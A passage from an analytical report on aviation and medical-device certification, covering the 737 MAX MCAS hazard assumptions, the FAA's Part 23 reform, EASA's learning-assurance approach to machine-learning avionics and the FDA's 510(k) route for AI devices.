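The third assumption came almost word for word from AC 25-7C, the FAA's flight-test guide. Boeing also appears to have taken its response time from guidance for test flights, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team the FAA convened. That guidance often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The first movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, enough for about 2.5 degrees at the same rate.

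Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. To check this, Boeing's pilots flew an engineering simulator that moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command. The test reproduced the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the falling nose. It left out the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and the alerts that warn pilots when the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A false angle-of-attack reading would set off both the stick shaker and these alerts.

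Boeing told the NTSB that the test examined how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. This made the test simpler, but the cause determines what else pilots see and hear while they try to work out what is wrong.

A separate Boeing analysis covered angle-of-attack failures, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. As a result, Boeing missed how MCAS had changed the simpler case of one false reading.

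In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Its pilots tried the change in a simulator and kept the same hazard rating, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the later software versions. Boeing had reasoned that several unwanted activations were no worse than one because the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each, an assumption that again followed the flight-test guide.

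Boeing also took a probability from the flight-test guide. It classified an MCAS failure outside the normal range of flight conditions as hazardous, which set a limit of one in 10 million hours. The guide put the chance of an aircraft being in those conditions at one in 1,000, and Boeing multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by that figure. MCAS could then meet the limit while failing about once in 10,000 hours, 1,000 times as often as it could have without the multiplication. The review team thought the FAA had meant the figure for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

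### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. They briefly extended the flaps and retracted them again, after which MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every movement but did not fully correct the last few.

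Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous stabiliser movement as a runaway and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off electric trim. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches, so the fault may not have looked like a runaway. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched off the electric trim only after several activations, turned it back on once, and then left it off.

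Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA had described the fault in an emergency directive and told pilots to use the runaway procedure. The left sensor on flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS movement. The crew then apparently switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase, and the Boeing engineering simulator that the review team tried did not reproduce those forces. The crew seem to have switched electric trim back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

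Two of the three flights the NTSB examined ended in a crash. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they cast serious doubt on an assumed failure rate of zero. The NTSB based its account on preliminary accident reports and noted that training and experience could also have affected how the pilots responded.

### What the reviews found in the guidance

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. It also criticised the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly but did not clearly explain how to account for those alerts. Because other aircraft might have the same weakness, the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to recheck every other US-certified airliner whose safety assessment relied on immediate pilot action.

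In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no way to evaluate how likely human error was with a particular design. It called for better ways to validate assumed pilot responses. The NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that it had found no studies supporting the pilot response times the FAA used. The three-second reaction time dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, so a reaction time that is realistic in a test flight may be much too short for an ordinary one.

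Manufacturers also had little reason to collect better evidence. The guidance required them to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use one second without measuring anything. A study might have found that pilots needed longer and forced an expensive redesign.

The team also called the guidance on safety assessments "geriatric". By 2001, a working group of regulators and industry had recommended changes to 25.1309 and its circular. EASA adopted them in 2003, but the FAA did not until 2024. This is decent evidence of lock-in, though newer guidance alone might not have prevented the crashes. EASA also approved the aircraft before the crashes, although it relied heavily on the FAA's work.

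### How much the accepted assumption explains

Poor disclosure also contributed. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the team found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, but the team's own text describes a more gradual failure. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS but described it across several documents, some of which never mentioned its extension to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the FAA officials who assessed training needs did not fully understand the system.

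Another problem was that the FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. The Boeing unit that did this had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

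The rules for modified aircraft made the fault easier to miss because they focused on the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS, the new function, did not affect them, so the process gave little reason to ask how the sensors might affect MCAS.

There are good reasons not to put most of the blame on the accepted assumption. Boeing used the same four assumptions on its other models, so they could not have caused the crashes without MCAS's particular design. The 1988 circular also called for engineers to consider warning information and any reasonably likely secondary effects. A false angle-of-attack reading was bound to set off other alerts, so a careful engineer could have included those alerts in the analysis without going beyond the circular. Boeing's own instructions were to remove a hazard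 through design before relying on pilots.

But better disclosure might not have exposed the weakness either, because an FAA reviewer would have seen that the four-second figure matched the agency's guidance. The accepted assumption therefore largely explains why Boeing had no measured response times for the MAX. It explains much less about why the simulator tests left out the alerts or why Boeing did not redo its safety analysis when MCAS changed. Weak disclosure and oversight better explain why nobody outside the company caught those omissions.

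### What the FAA changed

In section 115 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times to those failures. The FAA did so in AC 25.1309-1B, which it issued in August 2024 alongside a revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

Under the new circular, a manufacturer that relies on crew action should verify that the aircraft will give the necessary indications, that crews will recognise them and that they can reasonably be expected to respond successfully in time. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. If it cannot validate a critical assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that its conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. If Boeing had seriously examined a late response,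 it would have found it hard to defend grading the MCAS hazard as "major".

The circular still leaves a lot to judgement. It gives no standard response time, and the FAA still considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible. A manufacturer may assume that pilots will act correctly if it considers the indications recognisable and the workload manageable. Even in complex situations, the FAA states only that simulator tests "may" be needed. For modified aircraft such as the MAX, it still decides case by case how much new assessment is necessary.

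The 2024 rule lists several NTSB recommendations that it addresses, including one from 2014 about justifying assumptions, but none of the seven from the MAX report. In two of those seven, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to include those methods in its rules and guidance. In December 2024, GAMA (2024), a trade association of aircraft makers, published one possible method, in which engineers state their assumptions, break the crew's work into tasks and look for likely errors.

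## Small aeroplanes after the FAA moved technical detail into industry standards

Before the MAX crashes, the FAA made a much bigger change to its rules for small aeroplanes. In August 2017, a new version of Part 23 took effect, covering aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It replaced most of the detailed design rules with short statements of what a safe aeroplane must do. The detail moved to standards from ASTM International, an industry body that can revise them without a new federal regulation. If lock-in comes mainly from writing methods into law, this reform should have loosened it.

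### Why the FAA rewrote Part 23

The old rules sorted aeroplanes mainly by weight and engine type, which worked while light aeroplanes were simple. When manufacturers began building fast, complex ones, the FAA added stricter rules, often based on those for airliners, and some of these also applied to basic aeroplanes. Designs with new technology often did not fit the rules. The applicant then needed an exemption, a finding that the design was equally safe, or a special condition, which is an extra rule the FAA writes for an unusual feature.

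In 2013, a committee of regulators and industry representatives reported that most firms believed the only way to reduce the business risk of certification was to avoid novel designs and test methods, according to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016). This closely matches the lock-in hypothesis, although manufacturers had an interest in blaming the rules. Also in 2013, Congress passed a law telling the FAA to set safety objectives and use industry standards to clarify how designs could meet them.

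Some of the new rules are very short. The FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, according to *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The new rule broadly requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and to show clearly what they are for.

The FAA kept some numbers in the law, such as the requirement that many of the faster or larger aeroplanes be able to climb at a 4% gradient after take-off with all engines running. The manufacturer Textron wanted such figures moved into standards. The FAA refused because every general wording the committee had considered was subjective, so FAA staff might have had to compare each proposal with the old figures anyway. The FAA also could not think of a new design that would be equally safe but unable to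 meet them. That seems reasonable, since a fixed figure does little harm if it measures performance directly and every good design can reach it.

ASTM committee F44, whose members include manufacturers and aviation regulators from several countries, writes the detailed standards. The FAA then decides whether to accept each one and publishes the result. The FAA's first notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), listed 63 means of compliance based on 30 ASTM standards, 17 of them with changes by the FAA. Notices with almost the same title followed in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The latest, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on 18 November 2026. By comparison, almost 20 years passed between versions of the airliner software standard.

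As with advisory circulars, applicants may use other methods. They can also still use much of the old Part 23 as a means of compliance, so a firm that preferred the old rules could continue much as before.

### How the evidence on stalls and spins changed

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. If one wing stalls more than the other, the aeroplane can start to spin. The old requirement, *Spinning* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), gave makers of ordinary single-engine aeroplanes two options. They could have a test pilot spin the aeroplane for one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, and show that it recovered within one more turn, or they could show through a set of tests that it resisted spinning.

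The recovery test produced clear product evidence, but it did not address the most common kind of fatal spin. *Flight Test Data Driven Development of Means of Compliance* (Kish, Wilde and Kimberlin, 2019), an FAA-funded study, cites a European analysis of 57 stall and spin accidents. In 45 of them, the aeroplane was below 1,000 feet, where a pilot has little or no room to recover. The FAA acknowledged that it had focused on spin recovery for decades while the aeroplanes it certified kept going out of control too close to the ground.

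The FAA dropped the recovery test for single-engine aeroplanes not certified for aerobatics. Under the new rule, *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, these aeroplanes "must not have a tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight".

Several commenters objected to the wording. Air Tractor, whose aeroplanes work close to the ground, said it would be hard to prove compliance with an undefined phrase. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, asked which flight tests would be needed. The FAA replied that no single set of tests could suit every solution, because one maker might design an airframe that resists spinning and another might install a device that pushes the stick forward before a stall. A company called Optimal wanted to keep the recovery test for now, because aeroplanes that don't readily enter a spin tend to be difficult to recover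 from one. The FAA agreed that this had been true historically but still chose to focus on prevention.

ASTM responded with a points system called departure aversion. Under the 2018 version of its standard, an aeroplane first had to pass a series of stall and spin tests. It then earned points for its stall warning, its behaviour near a stall and extra safety equipment, and needed a minimum score in each. Kish and colleagues counted 90 or 114 flight-test conditions for a single-engine aeroplane with up to six passenger seats, depending on the option chosen. They reported that people in both the industry and the FAA worried about the cost and about whether some tests were unnecessarily dangerous.

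Kish and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative after 39 flights in seven types of aircraft. In some of their tests, the pilot keeps both feet on the floor instead of using the rudder, as an inexperienced pilot might near an airport. To pass, an aeroplane has to stay within fixed limits in some stalls and score at least 100 points out of 150. Stall behaviour and handling before a stall are worth 60 points each, and safety equipment is worth 30. An aeroplane with no equipment points would need 83% of the 120 points for flying qualities, while one with all 30 would need only 58%. The system rewards new warning technology, but it also lets equipment make up for worse handling, and someone has to decide how much of this trade-off is safe.

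In its November 2026 list, the FAA states that it does not "universally accept" departure aversion, though applicants may propose parts of the method for a particular project. It also removed descent arrest systems, such as whole-aircraft parachutes, from the ways to meet this requirement. A parachute can save the people on board, but it does not stop the aeroplane from going out of control.

A maker of a conventional single-engine aeroplane can submit flight-test results from stalls and a set of spin-resistance manoeuvres. The stall tests have numerical limits, such as the requirement that below 25,000 feet the pilot can keep the aeroplane from rolling or changing heading by more than 20 degrees. The reform changed the evidence, since showing recovery from a spin is no longer enough. But the generally accepted replacement is close to an option the old rule already offered, and the newer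 method still needs the FAA's agreement each time.

### How applicants propose their own methods

When an applicant wants to use its own method, the FAA first decides whether the proposed tests or design criteria would achieve the rule's safety purpose, then checks whether the aeroplane meets them. Under the old rules, staff in the FAA's regional certification offices handled most of this and consulted a central standards branch only in unusual cases. After the reform, the branch had to review applicants' own methods much more often, as well as any ASTM standard that the FAA had not yet accepted.

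GAO found that the branch struggled with the extra work. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its means of compliance. After accepting the first ASTM standards in 2018, the FAA did not accept or reject any more until September 2020, although ASTM issued four updates in between. This was partly because the FAA had moved the person who coordinated these reviews to other work in April 2019. The backlog could also create more work for the branch, because a firm that wanted to use a newer ASTM standard had to ask it for individual approval.

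Even accepted standards caused extra paperwork. One rule might correspond to several ASTM standards, or to a few paragraphs within one, and the FAA had no detailed guide matching rules to standards. Staff at one office said an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as under the old rules.

Some FAA staff and company representatives also told GAO that they checked proposals against the old Part 23 to make sure they omitted nothing important. This is a sensible precaution when the new rule is only a sentence long. However, the old methods can then remain the benchmark after they are no longer in the law, and a firm with a very different method may have to explain every departure from them.

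The FAA has since dealt with several of these problems, according to the recommendations record for GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020). In March 2022, it published a table linking each rule to the relevant ASTM standards, and in June it issued a guide to documenting proposed methods. An April 2023 memo made the managers of technical sections responsible for approving those methods.

### Electric aeroplanes and air taxis

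Electric aircraft are a good test of the reform because the old rules assumed conventional engines. One company developing a vertical-takeoff electric air taxi told GAO that the new rules had let it pursue certification sooner, and that without them it would have applied in another country first. This is some evidence that flexible rules attract new designs, but it comes from one company whose aircraft had not yet been approved.

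The FAA later moved winged, vertical-takeoff air taxis partly outside the new system. In 2022, it decided to certify them as a special class, with criteria for each design that draw heavily on Part 23. It published the final criteria for Joby Aviation's air taxi in March 2024.

Conventional-looking electric aeroplanes remain under Part 23, but there is no generally accepted way to show that their propulsion systems comply. ASTM published a standard for electric propulsion in 2022 and one for the electrical systems of electric and hybrid aeroplanes in 2019. In November 2026, the FAA still accepted both only project by project. The FAA says its whole list of accepted methods is for traditional aeroplanes and that novel designs may need modified methods. Applicants with electric aeroplanes must also agree with the FAA's policy staff on how to show protection against strong radio signals.

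This caution could be justified, since regulators have little service experience with electric propulsion. But it means the firms with the newest technology get the least predictability from the accepted standards.

### What the reform promised and what has happened

In 2016, the FAA estimated that the reform would cost $3.9 million and bring $27.8 million in benefits, with $17.9 million from better safety and $9.9 million from lower costs. In *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance*, the pilots' association AOPA expected manufacturers to gain both the opportunity and the incentive to innovate. It pointed out, for example, that the new rules did not require manufacturers to demonstrate crash protection with a sled test.

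The results so far are much less specific.

| Aim | GAO's findings in 2020 | FAA data from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Staff and firms said certification could take longer than before | Approval times under the new rules had fallen |
| More innovation | No new aeroplane designs approved, 11 under review | No special conditions or exemptions issued under the new rules |
| Better safety | Too early to judge | Too few aircraft in service to analyse trends |

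Certification often takes years and the rules were less than three years old in 2020, so the lack of approved designs was not a sign of failure. The FAA had also approved 11 modifications to existing aeroplanes under the new rules. One firm gained approval for electronic cockpit displays that can replace instruments driven by a vacuum pump, which the FAA says are more likely to fail. Applicants for modifications could choose to stay under the older rules, so at least some firms seem to have found the new ones useful.

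The 2025 data are encouraging but weak. Approval times fell, but they were long to begin with, and GAO gives no figures comparing them with times under the old rules. The lack of special conditions is also weak evidence about innovation, because the rules are so general that few designs need one, and makers may still have to negotiate a means of compliance. The count also leaves out special-class air taxis, which are some of the most novel aircraft the FAA reviews.

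The reform arguably moved work from rule-writers to applicants and reviewers. GAO's 2020 interviews support this, though they also suggest that poor preparation made the problem worse. The FAA had delayed the rules by eight months to train staff and write guidance, yet reviewers still didn't know how much detail to ask for or who should approve a proposal. A conventional aeroplane should now be easier to certify, because its maker can choose from a long list of accepted standards.

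Novel designs still need individual negotiation, as they did under the old rules. To judge whether the reform helped them, the FAA would have to compare the time and cost of agreeing a special condition with those of agreeing a new means of compliance. Its 2025 data do not include that comparison.

The FAA publishes special conditions, but an applicant's own means of compliance is confidential. Some FAA staff told GAO that this confidentiality could make it hard for firms that modify or repair an aeroplane to work out how it originally met the rules, and whether their changes would affect that. FAA officials replied that these methods had always been confidential, but the old detailed rules had made them easier to guess. Confidentiality gives firms more reason to be the first to develop a method, since competitors can't simply copy it. But a better test may stay inside one company unless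 that company helps ASTM turn it into a standard.

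## Machine learning in aircraft and Europe's draft means of compliance

Even in an unusual aircraft such as an electric aeroplane, engineers design each part of the motor to meet a written requirement. They don't design the detailed behaviour of a trained neural network this way. Instead, a computer adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. EASA and the FAA both accept that existing software standards are not enough for such systems, but in late 2026 neither has a generally accepted compliance route for them. Europe's planned route is still a draft, so firms do not yet routinely produce the evidence it would require.

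### Why the software route does not fit

In a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft, the code that runs the neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies numbers from the image by the weights, adds up the results, typically replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats this for the next layer. One ordinary image will usually produce both positive and negative totals, so it can exercise every branch of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% structural coverage. Because the branches are so simple, that test could satisfy even the MC/DC rule. With random weights in place of the trained ones, the coverage report would look just as good, but the system could no longer recognise an aircraft.

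Tracing requirements to code also fails, because an engineer cannot say which requirement a particular weight helps meet, or turn "detect aircraft within three kilometres" into rules about pixels.

Mathematical proof works for some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how the tool Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can state precisely what the answer should be in certain situations. Nobody has an equally precise definition of what an aircraft looks like in a photograph, so most of the evidence for camera systems still has to come from tests on examples.

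### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's answer is learning assurance. This means planned work to show "that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. As Aviation Today (2021) reported, EASA and the company Daedalean used a visual traffic detector to work out how a network could, in theory, go through this process. For such a system, the main steps are:

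1. The developer defines the operating conditions, known as the operational design domain. These might include altitude, weather, light, and the size and distance of the aircraft the system has to detect.
2. The developer specifies what data the network needs and checks that the images represent those conditions and have correct labels. Separate sets of images serve for training, for tuning the design and for the final test.
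3. The developer trains the network and records the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can trace how each version came about.
4. Testers check whether the network generalises, meaning that it works on images it has not seen before. They also check whether small disturbances, such as noise in the image, change its answers.
5. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse. Rounding the weights to save memory, for example, could change some answers. The ordinary software and hardware standards still apply to this work.

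Much of this is process evidence, but the tests of generalisation are product evidence. They include a statistical estimate of how well the finished product performs, which DO-178C does not require.

That estimate is reliable only if the operating conditions are well defined. Stefani (2026) notes that EASA wants applicants to show that they have covered the whole domain. If a developer divides ten conditions into five ranges each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and collecting even one image of each would be an enormous job. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining the domain because developers had no further guidance. A developer who forgets a condition can still produce evidence that looks complete, much as a tester can reach full MC/DC coverage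 of software that lacks a necessary check.

### How many test cases an error rate needs

One objective in EASA's 2024 concept paper is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, upper limits on how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than it did when measured. Bounds calculated from a network's size are usually far too loose to be useful for large networks, so fresh test cases are very important.

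Suppose a firm wants to estimate its detector's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate misses the true rate by ε or more after n independent tests:

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The result holds for any network and any true error rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or about 74,000. A firm needs fewer cases if its network makes no errors in testing. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites the standard rule that n independent trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3/n. By that rule, 300 error-free trials show a rate below about 1%.

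A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can collect 18,400 images in about ten minutes, but getting independent images is much harder. Successive images show almost the same view of the aircraft and sky, so the network will tend to get them all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, thousands of images drawn equally from 100 encounters provide only as much evidence as 100 independent test cases, and the margin grows from one percentage point to about 14. If a test aircraft could stage 20 separate encounters a day, collecting 18,400 images, one from each encounter, would take about two and a half years.

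Developers can also lose independence by using the test results to choose a network. If they try 100 versions on the same images and pick the best, its score may be partly luck. Guaranteeing the one-point margin for all 100 versions at once takes about 41,500 cases. This is a good reason to keep a final test set that the designers never see.

The operating conditions also have to stay the same. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of aircraft in ordinary light and 10% when the sun is low, and 5% of the test cases have a low sun. Its average error rate in the test is then about 1%. An operator that flies half its hours with a low sun would see an error rate of 5.25%, even though the network had not changed and the original test was sound. Tan adds that such guarantees apply only to a fixed configuration, so a firm that retrains its network needs new evidence.

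An error rate per image is also different from a failure rate per flight. If a detector misses 1% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of it missing five in a row is one in 10 billion. But a low sun that hides an aircraft in one image will probably hide it in the next four. Butler and Finelli's warning about software versions that fail together applies here.

### From a research report to proposed rules

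EASA developed these ideas with industry. EASA and Daedalean published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020 and a second report in 2021. EASA then turned the research into concept papers. The first, in 2021, covered Level 1 systems, which assist people. The second, Issue 02 of March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI share a task and the AI may act under human oversight.

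The concept papers set out objectives and "anticipated" means of compliance, so firms that follow them do not gain the presumption of compliance that comes with EASA's formally accepted means. The papers still influence what firms produce. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA already uses them to set conditions for individual projects, and expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. A method can therefore start to become standard practice before a regulator formally accepts it.

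On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for formal material, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of meeting them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, supervised (which uses examples labelled with the right answer) and unsupervised (which looks for patterns in unlabelled data). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the rules for particular parts of aviation.

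Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable. EASA's guidance is less strict. It calls for explanations that engineers and pilots can understand, with extra safety measures where full insight into a network is not possible.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. By then, the agency had also consulted on Issue 03 of its concept paper. EASA (2026) said this version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with nobody present. EASA's exploratory guidance is therefore covering new techniques before its first formal rules are final.

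### How the AI Act reaches aviation law

NPA 2025-07 is also EASA's response to the EU AI Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but Article 108 amended the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

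*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law, on matters such as air operations, aerodromes and the training of air traffic controllers. The instruction has applied since 27 July 2026, although the Omnibus delayed the Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products until August 2028. The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world testing of these systems, which could give developers more product evidence.

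The EU called the extra articles a technical correction, and the phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. The Omnibus states that the Commission should consider aviation's particular features and leave its existing approval system alone. The arrangement for machinery is firmer, because the Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, with protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards written for the Act.

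The Omnibus gives aviation no similar deadline or temporary presumption. A firm that builds a traffic detector could follow every harmonised standard under the AI Act and still have to show EASA separately that its system is safe.

### The joint standard and the FAA's approach

Aircraft makers want one compliance route that works in both the United States and Europe, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning. Its draft is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

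The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning in networks that do not change after training, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. Developers can use it only for levels C and D, where the worst effect of a failure is "major" or "minor". It leaves out information security and human factors (how people understand and respond to a system).

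An early ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but Tan reports that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a publication target of 31 December 2026 when last updated in October. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first firms to use the standard may have to interpret it without them.

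EASA has mainly worried about whether the standard would arrive in time for its own rules. The FAA has a more basic objection, which according to Bezzecchi and colleagues is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little about how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA wants evidence about properties such as expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how well the data cover the valid inputs. The committee replies that its approach is based on performance, because developers have to set performance requirements for the whole system. But the FAA's list would lead firms more directly to produce evidence about the finished product.

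The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, sets out principles but no detailed compliance route. The FAA plans to use existing approval processes where it can, start with low-risk systems and learn from real projects. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and will begin with learned AI.

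Collins Aerospace and the FAA have already agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. The system is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

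This case is encouraging, although Cofer, one of the people describing it, works for Collins. The system was also unusually easy to test, because Collins could presumably use the original algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many inputs as it wanted. The maker of a camera system has to collect and label real images. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed guidance on common uses of AI, so that other firms can see what evidence they will accept.

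### Whether starting with simpler systems protects safety

SAE and EUROCAE say the scope limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The required test times broadly support this, because direct testing stops being practical at roughly the boundary between levels B and C. To show with 95% confidence that a system stays within the limit for "major" failures (level C), testers need about four months without a failure on 100 test rigs. The limit for "hazardous" failures (level B) is 100 times stricter, so the same rigs would have to run for 34 years without a failure.

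Ordinary level A software cannot pass such a test either, but regulators have decades of experience with the process used to develop it and little comparable experience with learning assurance. Excluding networks that keep learning in flight is also sensible, because the test results would apply to a version that no longer existed.

The level limit gives firms a reason to assume that pilots will notice a mistake and correct it, because a firm can use the new route if it grades a failure as major but not if it grades it as hazardous. Boeing made that assumption when it rated unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as major. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is one part of a larger system, but that rule would not correct an optimistic assumption about pilots. The standard's first issue leaves out human factors, so regulators will have to check such assumptions under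 other guidance.

The limits could also favour an early method, supervised learning, because it would be the only kind of machine learning with a published standard. The committee has spent seven years on the first issue of that standard. A second issue is meant to cover more techniques, but the committee's web page gives no date for it and lists only a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

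There is no good evidence of lock-in yet because the standard is still unpublished. EASA's work so far somewhat supports the enabling hypothesis. The agency asked for generalisation bounds before there was a settled way to produce them. MLEAP, a two-year research project, then studied practical methods for producing them and for checking whether data are complete and representative. EASA is also following work on formal proof and on monitors that check a network during flight. If the final rules still state what firms must show and leave the method open, firms could adopt these techniques without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

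## Medical devices cleared by comparison with an earlier device

Each year the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorises several hundred that use AI, while aviation regulators are still working out how firms should show that a neural network is safe. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, covering about 1,195 different devices. About 96% came through 510(k), a route that dates from 1976 and is named after a section of US law.

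A firm that uses this route has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, a device already legally on the US market. The firm therefore gathers evidence mainly about whether the new device is like the old one. This evidence is useful if the old device has a good record, but much less useful if nobody tested the old device properly.

### What each route requires

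Before 1976, the FDA generally did not review medical devices before firms sold them. That year, Congress created three classes of device based on risk. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the original plan was for high-risk (Class III) devices to need premarket approval. The Institute explains that Congress meant the 510(k) route, which clears a device by comparison with an earlier one, to be temporary while the FDA classified devices already on sale, but it became the usual route.

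To decide whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, the FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the firm must show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Firms often show this with laboratory tests alone.

| Route | When a firm uses it | What the firm has to show | AI authorisations to June 2026 |
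|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A suitable predicate exists | The device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | The device is new, has no predicate and poses low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for its type | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Evidence about the device itself gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | 21 |

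Premarket approval is the most demanding route, but it doesn't always involve a randomised trial, as the cardiologist Rita Redberg pointed out in a 2013 article from the University of California, San Francisco.

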